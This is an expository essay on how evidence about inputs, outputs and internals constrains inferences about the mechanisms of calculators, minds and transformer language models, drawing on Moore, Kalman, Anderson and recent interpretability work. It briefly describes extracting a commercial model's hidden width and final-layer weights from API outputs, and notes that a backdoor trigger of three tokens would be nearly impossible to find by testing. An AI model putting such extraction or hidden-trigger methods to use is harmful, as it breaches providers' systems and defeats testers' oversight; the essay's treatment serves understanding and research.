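# Inferring the mechanism of a black-box system: how evidence about internals constrains claims about language models and minds

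## Black boxes, mechanisms and kinds of evidence

A black box is a system that investigators study through its inputs and outputs, because they either do not know its internal workings or do not use them. Inferring its mechanism means working out how it turns inputs into outputs. Psychologists have long had this problem with the human mind, and computer scientists now have it with large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as systems that their makers do not understand, because the solutions the models find consist of billions of numerical connections that no person wrote.

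The same difficulty arises with a much simpler device. Three pocket calculators could all multiply whole numbers from 0 to 999 without ever making a mistake, but use different methods. The table calculator stores all one million products and looks up the one it needs. The adding calculator works out 412 × 7 by adding 412 to a running total seven times. The shifting calculator writes 7 in binary as 111 (4 + 2 + 1) and works through the digits from right to left, starting with the value 412. If a digit is 1, it adds the current value to the total. After each digit, it doubles the value by shifting its binary form one place to the left.

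All three calculators display 2,884. Typing in more problems would not help a person tell them apart, even if they worked through all one million and recorded every answer. The calculators do differ in other ways.

| | Table calculator | Adding calculator | Shifting calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | about 20 million binary digits | a few registers of 20 digits | a few registers of 20 digits |
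| Steps for 900 × 3, and for 3 × 900 | 1, and 1 | 3, and 900 | 2, and 10 |
| Totals in the register during 412 × 7 | 2,884 | 412, 824, 1,236, 1,648, 2,060, 2,472, 2,884 | 412, 1,236, 2,884 |
| Likely wrong answer to 412 × 7 after a fault | any number, with neighbouring problems unaffected | 2,472 or 3,296 (one addition too few or too many) | 1,236 (the digit worth 4 lost) |

The memory figure for the table follows from the largest product, 998,001, which takes 20 binary digits. Extending the range to 9,999 would multiply the number of entries by a hundred, while the other two designs would need only slightly wider registers, the small stores that hold numbers in use. An investigator who learns that the case has room for a thousand digits can therefore rule out the full table without pressing a key. The size of such tables also matters to philosophers who ask whether a look-up device could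 be intelligent. Errors are less dependable evidence of the design. A shifting calculator that loses the digit worth 1 gives 2,472, as does an adding calculator that stops one addition early.

The user has a reason to care which device is in the case, because the table has no entry for 1,200 × 3, while the other two devices keep working. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models. Two models with identical test results may work differently, with one relying on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on brittle shortcuts. Unless someone looks inside, nobody can tell which is which until something goes wrong.

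*Behaviour* here means the outputs that a system gives to inputs. Response times count separately, as evidence about processing. A *mechanism* is the set of internal states, and the steps that transform them, by which the system gets from input to output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, add that a mechanistic explanation names the parts, what each part does and how they fit together, so it also covers what would happen if someone altered a part. *Underdetermination* means that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible mechanisms. This is normal when the evidence is behaviour alone, and there are mathematical results on how much can be inferred from inputs and outputs.

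Even a regular pattern of behaviour may have little to do with how a system works. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a box that emits electrical spikes. A double spike nearly always comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after a particular pair of long-short signals. A simulation of this pattern would be easy to program but would teach us almost nothing about the box, because the box transmits English words in Morse code and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box were given German text, the regularity would disappear even though the wiring stayed the same.

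### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn also supplied the standard terms for how closely two systems match. They are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs to the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm (step-by-step procedure) on the same representations (internal states that stand for things, such as a 7 or the binary digits 111). The three calculators are weakly equivalent, but no two are strongly equivalent. Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* follows Pylyshyn in a stricter usage, which requires strongly equivalent systems to share an architecture as well, meaning the basic operations built into the machine, from which it composes everything else.

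A program can achieve weak equivalence by simple means. The textbook describes PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Psychiatrists who compared its conversations with those of real patients could not reliably tell them apart. Joseph Weizenbaum's earlier program ELIZA fitted users' sentences into templates and built its replies from them. Weizenbaum had not tried to model the understanding of language, but some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

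Psychologists who want more than this look for side effects of the processing, which a system produces in addition to its answer. Pylyshyn lists relative difficulty (which problems take longer or go wrong more often), the kinds of error, and the intermediate states the system passes through. In the calculator example, these correspond to the step counts, faults and register totals.

### Levels of explanation

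"How does it work?" can mean several things, and some disputes about mechanism are about which one is meant. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed analyzing information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and the procedure, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry it out. Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the cashier rings up the goods in. Addition has this property, so arithmetic is the right account of the problem the register solves. This account doesn't determine whether the register works in decimal or binary, or whether it uses gears or chips.

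The three calculators agree at the computational level, since each gives 2,700 for both 900 × 3 and 3 × 900, but they differ at the algorithmic level. Two shifting calculators, one built from relays and the other from silicon, would differ only in implementation.

A claim about mechanism usually concerns the algorithmic level, and often also which parts carry out which step. Ku and colleagues apply Marr's scheme to language models by placing the training objective at the computational level and the network's artificial neurons and connections at the implementation level. Their account hardly involves the chips that run the network.

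Pylyshyn uses the example of a calculator to show that different facts about a system need explanations at different levels. The calculator's faint printing needs an electrical or mechanical explanation. It takes longer to compute the logarithms of large numbers than of small ones, and explaining that requires a description of its algorithm. It is especially quick at the logarithm of 1, perhaps because that answer is stored in memory. Its last digit is sometimes off by one because of the size of its registers and its rounding rule. An explanation at the wrong level can be true but useless. Millière and Buckner call one version of this mistake the Re-description Fallacy. Saying that a language model just predicts the next token, or just multiplies matrices, restates what it does without explaining its procedure.

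### A transformer language model in outline

Most current language models are transformers, a design of neural network that dates from 2017. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each with two main components. *Attention* moves information between positions in the text. At every position the network computes a "query" and a "key", and the better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more information flows from the second position to the first. The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic of a layer is a sum:

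vector out = vector in + output of attention + output of MLP

Each component thus adds to the vector without overwriting it, so researchers can separate the result into the contributions of single components. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason why transformers are suited to analysis.

After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A single run from input to prediction is called a *forward pass*. To write a whole answer, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

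The network's *weights* are the numbers that fix how each component operates, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, like the totals in a calculator's registers.

The weights are set by training. During *pretraining*, an automatic procedure adjusts them a little at a time so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a very large collection of text. Developers then usually add further stages, such as *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes a method for multiplication into the model at any stage, so a model that multiplies correctly may have memorised products, learned a procedure, or done some of each.

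A chat product's answer may come from software outside its language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the ordinary software around the model, which can call external tools. If the harness sends 412 × 7 to a calculator program, the correct answer is not evidence about arithmetic inside the network. An investigator therefore has to decide first whether the question is about the model or the whole product.

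### What an investigator can see

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run this *open-weight* model, record every activation and change any of them, although the training data often stay secret. With a *closed* model, outsiders send text to a company's servers and receive text back, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They can also time the replies, but server load affects the timing too. Ku and colleagues compare these outsiders to psychologists before modern neuroscience.

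Researchers can inspect the human brain only partially. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow, and each point in the image covers a very large number of neurons. Electrodes can record single neurons, but only a tiny fraction of them. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a living person's brain or a complete record of what that person has learned from. However, experimenters can measure people's response times under controlled conditions and ask them what they were doing.

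The open-weight model is by far the easiest case, but only in the sense that its numbers are available. As Millière and Buckner note, one could write out a language model completely, as a single gigantic mathematical function, and still have no explanation of why it behaves as it does in a given context. Similarly, a printout of every voltage in the shifting calculator would not explain its behaviour until somebody recognised the binary digits in it.

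### Weighing evidence between mechanisms

A piece of evidence helps to decide between two mechanisms only if it is more probable under one than under the other. How far it should move an investigator follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence under mechanism A ÷ its probability under mechanism B)

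The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. When it equals 1, the evidence does not help with this choice, however much of it there is.

Suppose an examiner has one of the three calculators in a sealed case and gives each design a probability of one third. She tries a thousand multiplications, and every answer is right. Any of the three designs would almost certainly produce that result, so each likelihood ratio is 1 and the probabilities stay at one third.

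Next she times 900 × 3 and 3 × 900. Both use the same keys and display the same answer, so neither typing nor display can account for a difference. She finds that 3 × 900 takes more than ten times as long. Suppose the probability of that finding is 0.8 for the adding calculator, rather than 1, because a sensible designer might have made it swap the numbers and count with the smaller one. Suppose it is 0.1 for the shifting calculator, where ten steps against two should give a factor of about five, and 0.02 for the table calculator, where only some disturbance of the timing would produce it. The odds of adding against shifting then rise from 1:1 to 8:1, and the odds of adding against the table rise to 40:1. The resulting probabilities are about 87% for adding, 11% for shifting and 2% for the table.

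Her conclusion also depends on the odds she started with. If she had known that manufacturers greatly prefer shifting, and had started at 6 to 1 in its favour, the same measurement would have left her at only 4 to 3 in favour of adding.

Timing the same pair again would add less evidence than the formula seems to imply. Likelihood ratios from separate observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent given the mechanism, and ten readings from one faulty stopwatch are not, because they share the fault. Inspecting the registers can also mislead, but for different reasons, so a result that agrees with the stopwatch adds more evidence than an eleventh reading would.

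The weak point of the calculation is that the values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.02 rest on assumptions about the hardware, chiefly that one addition takes about as long as another. The examiner can check this for a calculator, but how long a basic mental step takes in a person is itself part of what researchers want to find out. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical article on choosing between models of cognition, concludes that mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain processes that realise them. The rule also divides belief only among the mechanisms on the examiner's list. Her list did not include a calculator that stores the products of small numbers and adds for the rest, which could have passed both of her tests.

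## What inputs and outputs can settle in theory

The examiner with the sealed calculator divided her belief among three designs. Mathematicians have studied what she could learn if she instead considered every machine of a certain kind and could press keys for as long as she liked. That depends largely on what she already knows about the machine. A mechanism is *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, the evidence fits only that mechanism or versions of it that differ only in their labels, such as the names of their states.

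### Finite-state machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published theorems about experiments on sealed machines. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states. Its output depends only on its current state, and its next state depends only on its current state and the input.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free collection of course materials, gives a simple case. A box has two buttons, labelled 0 and 1, and a light. Someone presses the buttons in various orders for an hour. Button 0 turns the light off if it was on, button 1 turns it on if it was off, and nothing else seems to happen. The obvious machine has two states, Off and On. But the box might contain this machine with four states:

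| State | Light | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | off | Off | On-1 |
| On-1 | on | Off | On-2 |
| On-2 | on | Off | On-3 |
| On-3 | on | Off | Off |

If both machines start with the light off, they agree on all 14 sequences of one, two or three presses. Of the 16 sequences of four, only 1111 distinguishes them, because the fourth press turns the light off in the larger machine. An hour of varied pressing would probably include four 1s in a row, but the designer could have required forty, which an hour of pressing would probably miss.

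Moore proved that no finite experiment can fully remove this problem, because some different machine would always have produced the same outputs. One such machine is the original with added states that count the presses. If the experiment had 1,000 presses, this machine matches the original for 1,000 presses and reverses the light from then on.

Such a rival needs extra states, so an upper limit on the number of states restricts which rivals are possible. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* lists two further conditions for identifying a machine. The machine must be *reduced*, meaning that no two of its states give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, since no test could tell such states apart. It must also be *strongly connected*, meaning that every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of inputs. Otherwise the machine could enter a set of states it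 can never leave, and tests could not reveal the rest.

Under these conditions, an experiment of limited length is enough, because the list of candidates is finite. A full description of a system with two states, two buttons and a light has four entries for the next state and two for the light, each with two options. That makes 2⁶ = 64 descriptions, or 128 candidates if the starting state is unknown. Any two candidates that ever behave differently do so within two presses, so each round of at most two presses can eliminate at least one of the two. After at most 254 presses, only candidates with identical behaviour remain.

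The box with the light needs far fewer. If it has no more than two states and its light is off at the start, the presses 0, 1, 1, 0 cover every entry in its table. If it may have four states, those presses are not enough, because the larger machine would respond to them the same way.

An experiment of limited length can still be impractically long. Yannakakis credits Moore with the example of a combination lock, a machine whose states form a row. The right input moves it one state forward, a wrong input sends it back to the beginning, and only the last state gives a different output. With *d* possible inputs and *n* states, there are *d*ⁿ⁻¹ combinations to try. A lock with two possible inputs and only 21 states has over a million. Similarly, suppose someone has trained a language model to behave differently after one particular string of three tokens. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens,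 a tester with no idea what the string looks like has 10¹⁵ strings to try.

Most machines are easier to test than locks. Yannakakis considers a tester who has a specification and wants to check that a box conforms to it. If the box has no more states than the specification, then for almost all specifications the length of the test needed grows only a little faster than the number of states times the number of inputs. But each extra state the box might have multiplies that length by the number of inputs. A tester without a specification can use an algorithm by Dana Angluin, which learns a machine efficiently if the machine can be reset. The algorithm also needs a teacher who confirms a correct guess and gives a counterexample to a wrong one, and someone investigating an unknown system usually doesn't have such a teacher.

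The reset button matters because an experiment can destroy the information it was meant to find. As *Inexhaustible uncertainty* recounts, Moore proved that there is a machine in which any two states can be told apart by some experiment, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. One such machine has four states, with the light on only in state 4. Input 0 takes both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, and takes state 2 to state 1. Input 1 takes both state 1 and state 2 to state 3, and takes state 3 to state 4. If the machine starts in state 1, pressing 0 first makes it impossible to rule out state 3 as the starting state, and pressing 1 first does the same for state 2.

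A second copy in the same starting state would solve the problem, because the investigator could press 0 on one and 1 on the other. Anyone who runs a language model can restart it with the same weights and the same text as often as they like. Psychologists cannot reset a person this way, because the person remembers the puzzle the second time.

Even a complete identification in Moore's sense does not reveal the algorithm. It yields the reduced machine, the smallest one with the observed behaviour. If the outputs are the final displays, all three calculators from the previous section have the same reduced machine, so the method would return the same diagram for each. The diagram does establish the minimum memory required. Any device that behaves like the four-state box must somehow distinguish at least four situations, and any calculator must retain the first number while the user types the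 second.

### Linear systems and neural networks

For some kinds of system, full knowledge of the behaviour reveals more about the internals. An early example is the linear systems that Rudolf Kalman studied in control engineering in the early 1960s. The state of a linear system is a list of numbers. At each step, the new state is a weighted sum of the old state and the input, and the output is a weighted sum of the state.

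Suppose a system has two memory traces, *a* and *b*, which fade at different speeds after an input *u*:

new a = 0.5a + u
new b = 0.9b + u
output = a + b

A single input of 1 produces outputs of 2, 1.4, 1.06 and so on. Now describe the same system by the sum *s* = *a* + *b* and the difference *d* = *a* − *b*:

new s = 0.7s − 0.2d + 2u
new d = −0.2s + 0.7d
output = s

The two versions give the same outputs for every possible input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can decide between them. A psychologist might describe the first version as two independent memories, one short and one long. The second version has two quantities that continually act on each other.

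Kalman proved that any two *minimal* linear systems with the same behaviour differ only by a change of coordinates, like the change from *a* and *b* to *s* and *d*. A system is minimal if it has no more state variables than its behaviour requires. The number of state variables and the rates of fading, here 0.5 and 0.9, are the same in all minimal systems with the same behaviour. Behaviour therefore shows that there are two time scales, but not that a separate part of the system is responsible for each. The assumption of minimality needs other support, because inputs and outputs could not reveal a third trace that never affected the output.

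Under the right conditions, a neural network's outputs leave even less freedom in what its internals could be. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, considers networks in which each node sums its weighted inputs, adds a constant called a threshold, and applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. Such a network's outputs obviously stay the same if one swaps nodes within a hidden layer along with their connections, or if one takes a hidden node and reverses the sign of its threshold and of every weight into or out of it. A hidden layer of three nodes has 6 orderings and 8 choices of sign, so there are 48 versions of the same network.

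By their theorem, if two networks of this type satisfy certain conditions and have the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of nodes in each layer and the same weights, apart from swapped nodes and flipped signs. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) contains the full proof.

The conditions exclude special cases. If all the weights are zero, the output is constant and carries no information about the network. If two hidden nodes have identical incoming weights and thresholds, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7 have the same effect as 0.5 and 0.5. Fefferman and Markel therefore require that the weights and thresholds be nonzero, that the thresholds within a layer differ in size, and that certain ratios of weights not be simple fractions. A network with randomly chosen weights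 would almost certainly meet these requirements.

The proof treats the input as a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. The S-shaped function stays bounded for real inputs, but it goes to infinity at evenly spaced points in the complex plane. For a first-layer node with weight 2 and threshold 1, these points lie directly above and below −0.5, spaced π/2 apart. Their spacing gives the weight and their position gives the threshold, apart from the sign. Infinitely many such points from the next layer cluster around each of these points. A mathematician can count the levels of clustering to find the number of layers, and then work out the weights one layer at a time.

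This requires knowing the exact output for every input, which no finite set of measurements provides. A later result came closer to practice for networks built from ReLUs, nodes that output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* proves that the boundaries between the regions where such a network is linear determine its weights, again up to changes that don't affect its outputs. Its algorithm approximates those boundaries from the network's outputs on chosen inputs, and it succeeded on both trained and untrained networks.

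Neither theorem carries over directly to a transformer, which has other components and more ways to change the weights without affecting the outputs. In the standard design, for example, attention depends on the product of queries and keys, so changing the weights to double every query and halve every key leaves the outputs the same.

Even someone who recovered all the weights of a language model would still have to work out what algorithm they implement, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. In a very small network, this can be easy. A node with two incoming weights of 20 and a threshold of −30 outputs nearly 1 if both inputs are 1, and nearly −1 if either is 0, so it works as an "and". A person can see this from the three numbers, but only because they know that the inputs are 0 or 1. For a node deep inside a large model, they would first have to find out what its inputs represent.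 Several accounts of the algorithm may also fit the same visible internals.

### The width of a language model

The *width* of a language model's last hidden layer can be worked out from its outputs with simple algebra. At the end of a forward pass, the model has a vector of *d* numbers for the current position, where *d* is the width. To choose the next token, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a weighted sum of those *d* numbers. The vocabulary is usually much larger than *d*; a model may have 100,000 tokens and a width of only a few thousand.

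A toy model with four tokens and a width of 2 has two hidden numbers, *p* and *q*. It gives the four tokens the scores *p*, *q*, *p* + *q* and 2*p* − *q*.

| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the last four columns. Row C equals row A plus twice row B, and any further prompt would also give a combination of A and B. The *rank* of the table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, and more prompts cannot raise it because every row comes from two hidden numbers. If the width were 3, a suitable third prompt would normally have given a row that was not a combination of A and B.

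The rank cannot exceed the width, and it equals the width if the prompts are varied enough and the final weights contain no redundancy. With real outputs, an investigator has to allow for rounding. When a service reports probabilities instead of scores, every row is off by an unknown constant, which can raise the rank by at most one.

Two groups used this fact on commercial models in 2024. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini's group told them about the method. Carlini's group also recovered the final layer's weights for Ada and Babbage, but only up to a change of coordinates,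 the same freedom Kalman found in linear systems.

The inference works because the outsiders already knew that a transformer ends in this kind of weighted sum. From the outputs alone, they could have learned only that the scores vary in a limited number of ways. The width limits what the model can hold at that point but doesn't reveal what the model does there.

### Pictures, propositions and mimicry

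Psychologists faced a version of the problem in the 1970s, in a dispute about mental imagery. A person who imagines a chess position might hold something like a picture, an array of coloured points. Or the person might store *propositions*, which are abstract statements that are true or false and not tied to the words of any language, such as the statement that the knight attacks the king. Both camps cited experiments and alleged flaws in the other theory.

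Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not determine which kind of representation underlies mental imagery. A representation predicts behaviour only when combined with the processes that use it, and a change in those processes can make up for a change in the representation.

Anderson divides a theory's processes into three. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus *S* into a representation. Transformation, *T*, turns one representation into another. Decoding, *D*, turns a representation into a response. In the simplest case the response is D(T(E(S))). Now let *f* be a rule that translates each representation of the first theory, say a picture, into one of the second, say a list of propositions, and let *f*⁻¹ translate back. The second theory can then use these processes:

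E\*(S) = f(E(S))
T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))
D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

When the steps run in sequence, the translations cancel and the response is again D(T(E(S))), so the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

The construction looks like cheating, since a hidden step in the propositional theory converts everything back into pictures. Anderson answered with an example that needs no conversion. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard had shown people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. A pictorial model of this task represents the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored letter.

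Anderson's propositional model describes the letter R by its six strokes, their lengths, the angles between them, and the direction of each important point from the letter's axis. To rotate the letter, the model changes only those directions, a few degrees at a time. It predicts the same response times as a model that rotates a picture, if both take steps of the same size and duration. Anderson thought that assuming an angle changes slowly was no more arbitrary than assuming a picture turns slowly.

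The general proof requires the mimicking theory to preserve every distinction that the original makes between representations, so a code that records only "long" or "short" cannot replace one that records exact lengths. It also requires a computable procedure for translating between the two theories' representations in both directions, which Anderson considered a very weak demand.

The condition on timing is more questionable. If *T* takes 10 milliseconds in the original theory and each of the two translations takes 4, the mimic has only 2 milliseconds left for *T* itself. Anderson assumes that the mimic can perform the operation that much faster. He concedes that adequate knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but replies that nobody had this knowledge and that simpler versions of *T*\*, like the changing angle, usually exist.

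Anderson also allowed that physiological data could in principle settle the dispute. If scientists opened a brain and saw a grid of points matching the pictured object, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the brain stores pictures. The evidence at the time was much less direct. Studies suggested that the right half of the brain was better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones, but this could also be because each half held different propositions, or different procedures for using them. Brain imaging has since supplied a kind of evidence he did not have.

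Failing that, theorists could ask which theory is simpler or more efficient. Anderson hoped this might show whether the mind has one code or several, though not what the codes are like. But the two criteria conflict. A single propositional code is simpler because it needs only one set of laws, while several specialized codes can be more efficient. For example, the designers of the programming language INTERLISP had added special formats for arrays and strings because lists could represent both, but slowly. By analogy, Anderson expected the mind to have three codes: spatial, verbal and abstract.

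### The replies to Anderson

Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, replied to Anderson within the year in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978). He accused Anderson of five fallacies and argued that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions.

He first argued that behavioural data can distinguish alternative models. Taken literally, this does not contradict Anderson, who wrote that many models make different predictions and that experiments can prove a model wrong, along with all its equivalents. Anderson's claim was about representations whose processes a theorist is free to choose.

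A more serious criticism concerns the translation rule *f*. Hayes-Roth rejected the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Suppose one theory stores a drawing on a coarse grid, in which lines of 10.1 and 10.2 units fill the same squares, while the other stores the exact lengths. No invertible function connects their states, and experiments can distinguish them because people should confuse the two lines if the first theory is right but not if the second is. Anderson's theorem still holds, since he could construct a propositional theory that rounds lengths in the same way. But the theorem guarantees only that some propositional theory matches the picture theory, and that theory may not be one that anybody has proposed.

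Hayes-Roth also objected to giving a propositional model equal credibility just because it can account for data that support image models. Bayes' rule partly supports him. A theory that would have fitted slow rotation, fast rotation or none gave the actual result a lower probability than a theory that required it. But Anderson's answer also has force here. A picture need not turn slowly either, and the prediction depends on an added assumption about how it turns, so the credit belongs to the picture and the assumption together.

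Hayes-Roth's two remaining criticisms matter less to the theorem. First, he disputed that propositional descriptions are parsimonious models. Anderson had counted simplicity in favour of a single propositional code, but he stated that his proof established nothing about which theory was simpler. Second, Hayes-Roth denied that image models are useless for research until someone spells them out in full. Anderson had complained that imagery theorists would not say exactly what an image is. Vague theories can inspire good experiments, but it is hard to tell whether an experiment has refuted one.

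Pylyshyn replied in 1979 with *Validating Computational Models*. He favoured propositions, but he did not accept that the form of representation was indeterminate. His objection rests on strong equivalence and the idea of a fixed architecture. If the same basic operations serve for many tasks, a theorist may not change their speeds to fit each experiment. A shifting calculator, for example, could imitate the timing of an adding calculator on 3 × 900 by idling for the rest of the 900 steps. But it would need an extra part whose only function is to waste time, so an examiner would be right to consider such a device unlikely.

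Anderson's theorem holds for theories with unrestricted processes, as Moore's does for machines with unrestricted numbers of states. Limiting the number of states made Moore's problem solvable, and limiting the processes can do the same for Anderson's. But the limit on processes has to be established independently, for instance by measuring how long a basic operation takes across many tasks. Pylyshyn was right to demand such independent evidence, which neither camp had in 1978.

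The theorem also allows more to be inferred about the mechanism than is often assumed. Anderson built the mimic to go through the same sequence of steps as the original, so both of his models of the letter task pass through the intermediate angles. He warned in a footnote that processes are probably also indeterminate to some extent, because different encoding and decoding can compensate for a different transformation. If independent evidence fixes the encoding and decoding, response times can support the claim that people turn the letter step by step, even while it remains open whether they turn a grid or a list of angles.

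## Behavioural experiments and what they show about mechanism

Anderson's theorem guarantees that a theory of mental imagery has some rival with the same predictions. But researchers usually compare a few proposed mechanisms, whose predictions match on most inputs but not all. A behavioural experiment can distinguish between these mechanisms if it uses inputs for which their predictions differ.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, describes a classic 1960 experiment in which the psychologist George Sperling showed people a grid of twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They could name only four or five. They may have taken in only that many, or they may have taken in all twelve and the rest faded while they were naming the first few. To find out, Sperling sounded a tone after the grid disappeared to tell people which row to report. If they had taken in only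 four or five letters from the whole grid, they should have known one or two in any given row. When the tone came immediately, they could name nearly the whole row. This advantage shrank as the delay before the tone grew, which also counts against a store that keeps the letters indefinitely.

Testing people on new material can help distinguish rule use from memorisation. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and the children said "wugs". A child who had only memorised the plurals of familiar words could not have recalled this one. Errors such as "goed" also suggest a rule, since adults don't say them. But neither result shows exactly which rule the child applies, and a child who copied the pattern of "bugs" would also say "wugs".

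Experimenters can also test a proposed mechanism by changing something that should make no difference if the mechanism is right. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recounts how investigators varied whether a crowd was present, whether Hans wore blinders, and whether the questioner knew the answer. If Hans was doing arithmetic, the questioner's knowledge should not have mattered, but he did well only when the questioner knew the answer. He was responding to cues that people gave unintentionally.

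Language models have failed similar tests. Konigsberg cites a 2023 experiment by Shi and colleagues, who inserted a sentence with irrelevant numbers into school maths problems. The scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. Konigsberg considers this consistent with memorisation and inconsistent with genuine reasoning. But the result doesn't rule out genuine reasoning, because a program that collects every number in the text and then reasons correctly would also fail, and easily distracted people do too. A better test of memorisation would change the numbers in the problem and leave out the extra sentence. A model that had memorised the answers should then fail, while the number-collecting program should succeed.

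### Models trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the orbits and applied to other problems, because it gives the force between any two bodies. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

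They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each next position. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. On solar systems outside the training data, the model's R² was above 0.9999. R² measures how well predictions fit, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

They then *fine-tuned* the model, which means training it further on a new task, to output the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples. A learner that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance, but the model predicted the forces poorly.

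In a larger version, the model learned to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems. The researchers used a program to find a formula that fit the model's predictions. Newton's formula makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's formula for every sample.

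Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. A simple example uses a world of five positions in a row. Every sequence of moves begins at position 1, and each move goes right, left or nowhere. "Right, right, left" and "right" both end at position 2. They label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on a small set of labelled sequences and record the labels it predicts for other sequences. They repeat this with many random labellings. A model that relies on position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different places.

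They applied the test to several kinds of network, including transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a summary forward. They also used the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board. In the table, a perfect score is 1, and an uninformative model scores 0.

| Network | Row of five: same state treated alike | Row of five: different states told apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states told apart |
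|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no pretraining | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained networks' top predictions were always legal in the row of five and legal about 90% of the time in Othello. But on Othello the pretrained transformer was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. For orbits, the experimenters used 100 data sets in which the output was a weighted sum of masses, velocities and positions. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

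A network's errors in Othello suggest that it may learn which moves are legal rather than the full board. A network fine-tuned to output the board often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same moves. To predict the next move, a network only needs to distinguish boards by the moves they allow. A transformer can reread the whole list of moves at every turn, so it doesn't have to carry forward everything that later turns will require.

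These experiments measure how a model learns from new examples, so they don't settle what it computes when it predicts an orbit. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the original computation might use a quantity even if a few examples are not enough to connect it to a new output. The force test is also harder to interpret because a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The positions therefore contain little information about that mass, which Newton's formula requires and the comparison model received directly. This could explain why the formulas got mass wrong, but not why they left out distance.

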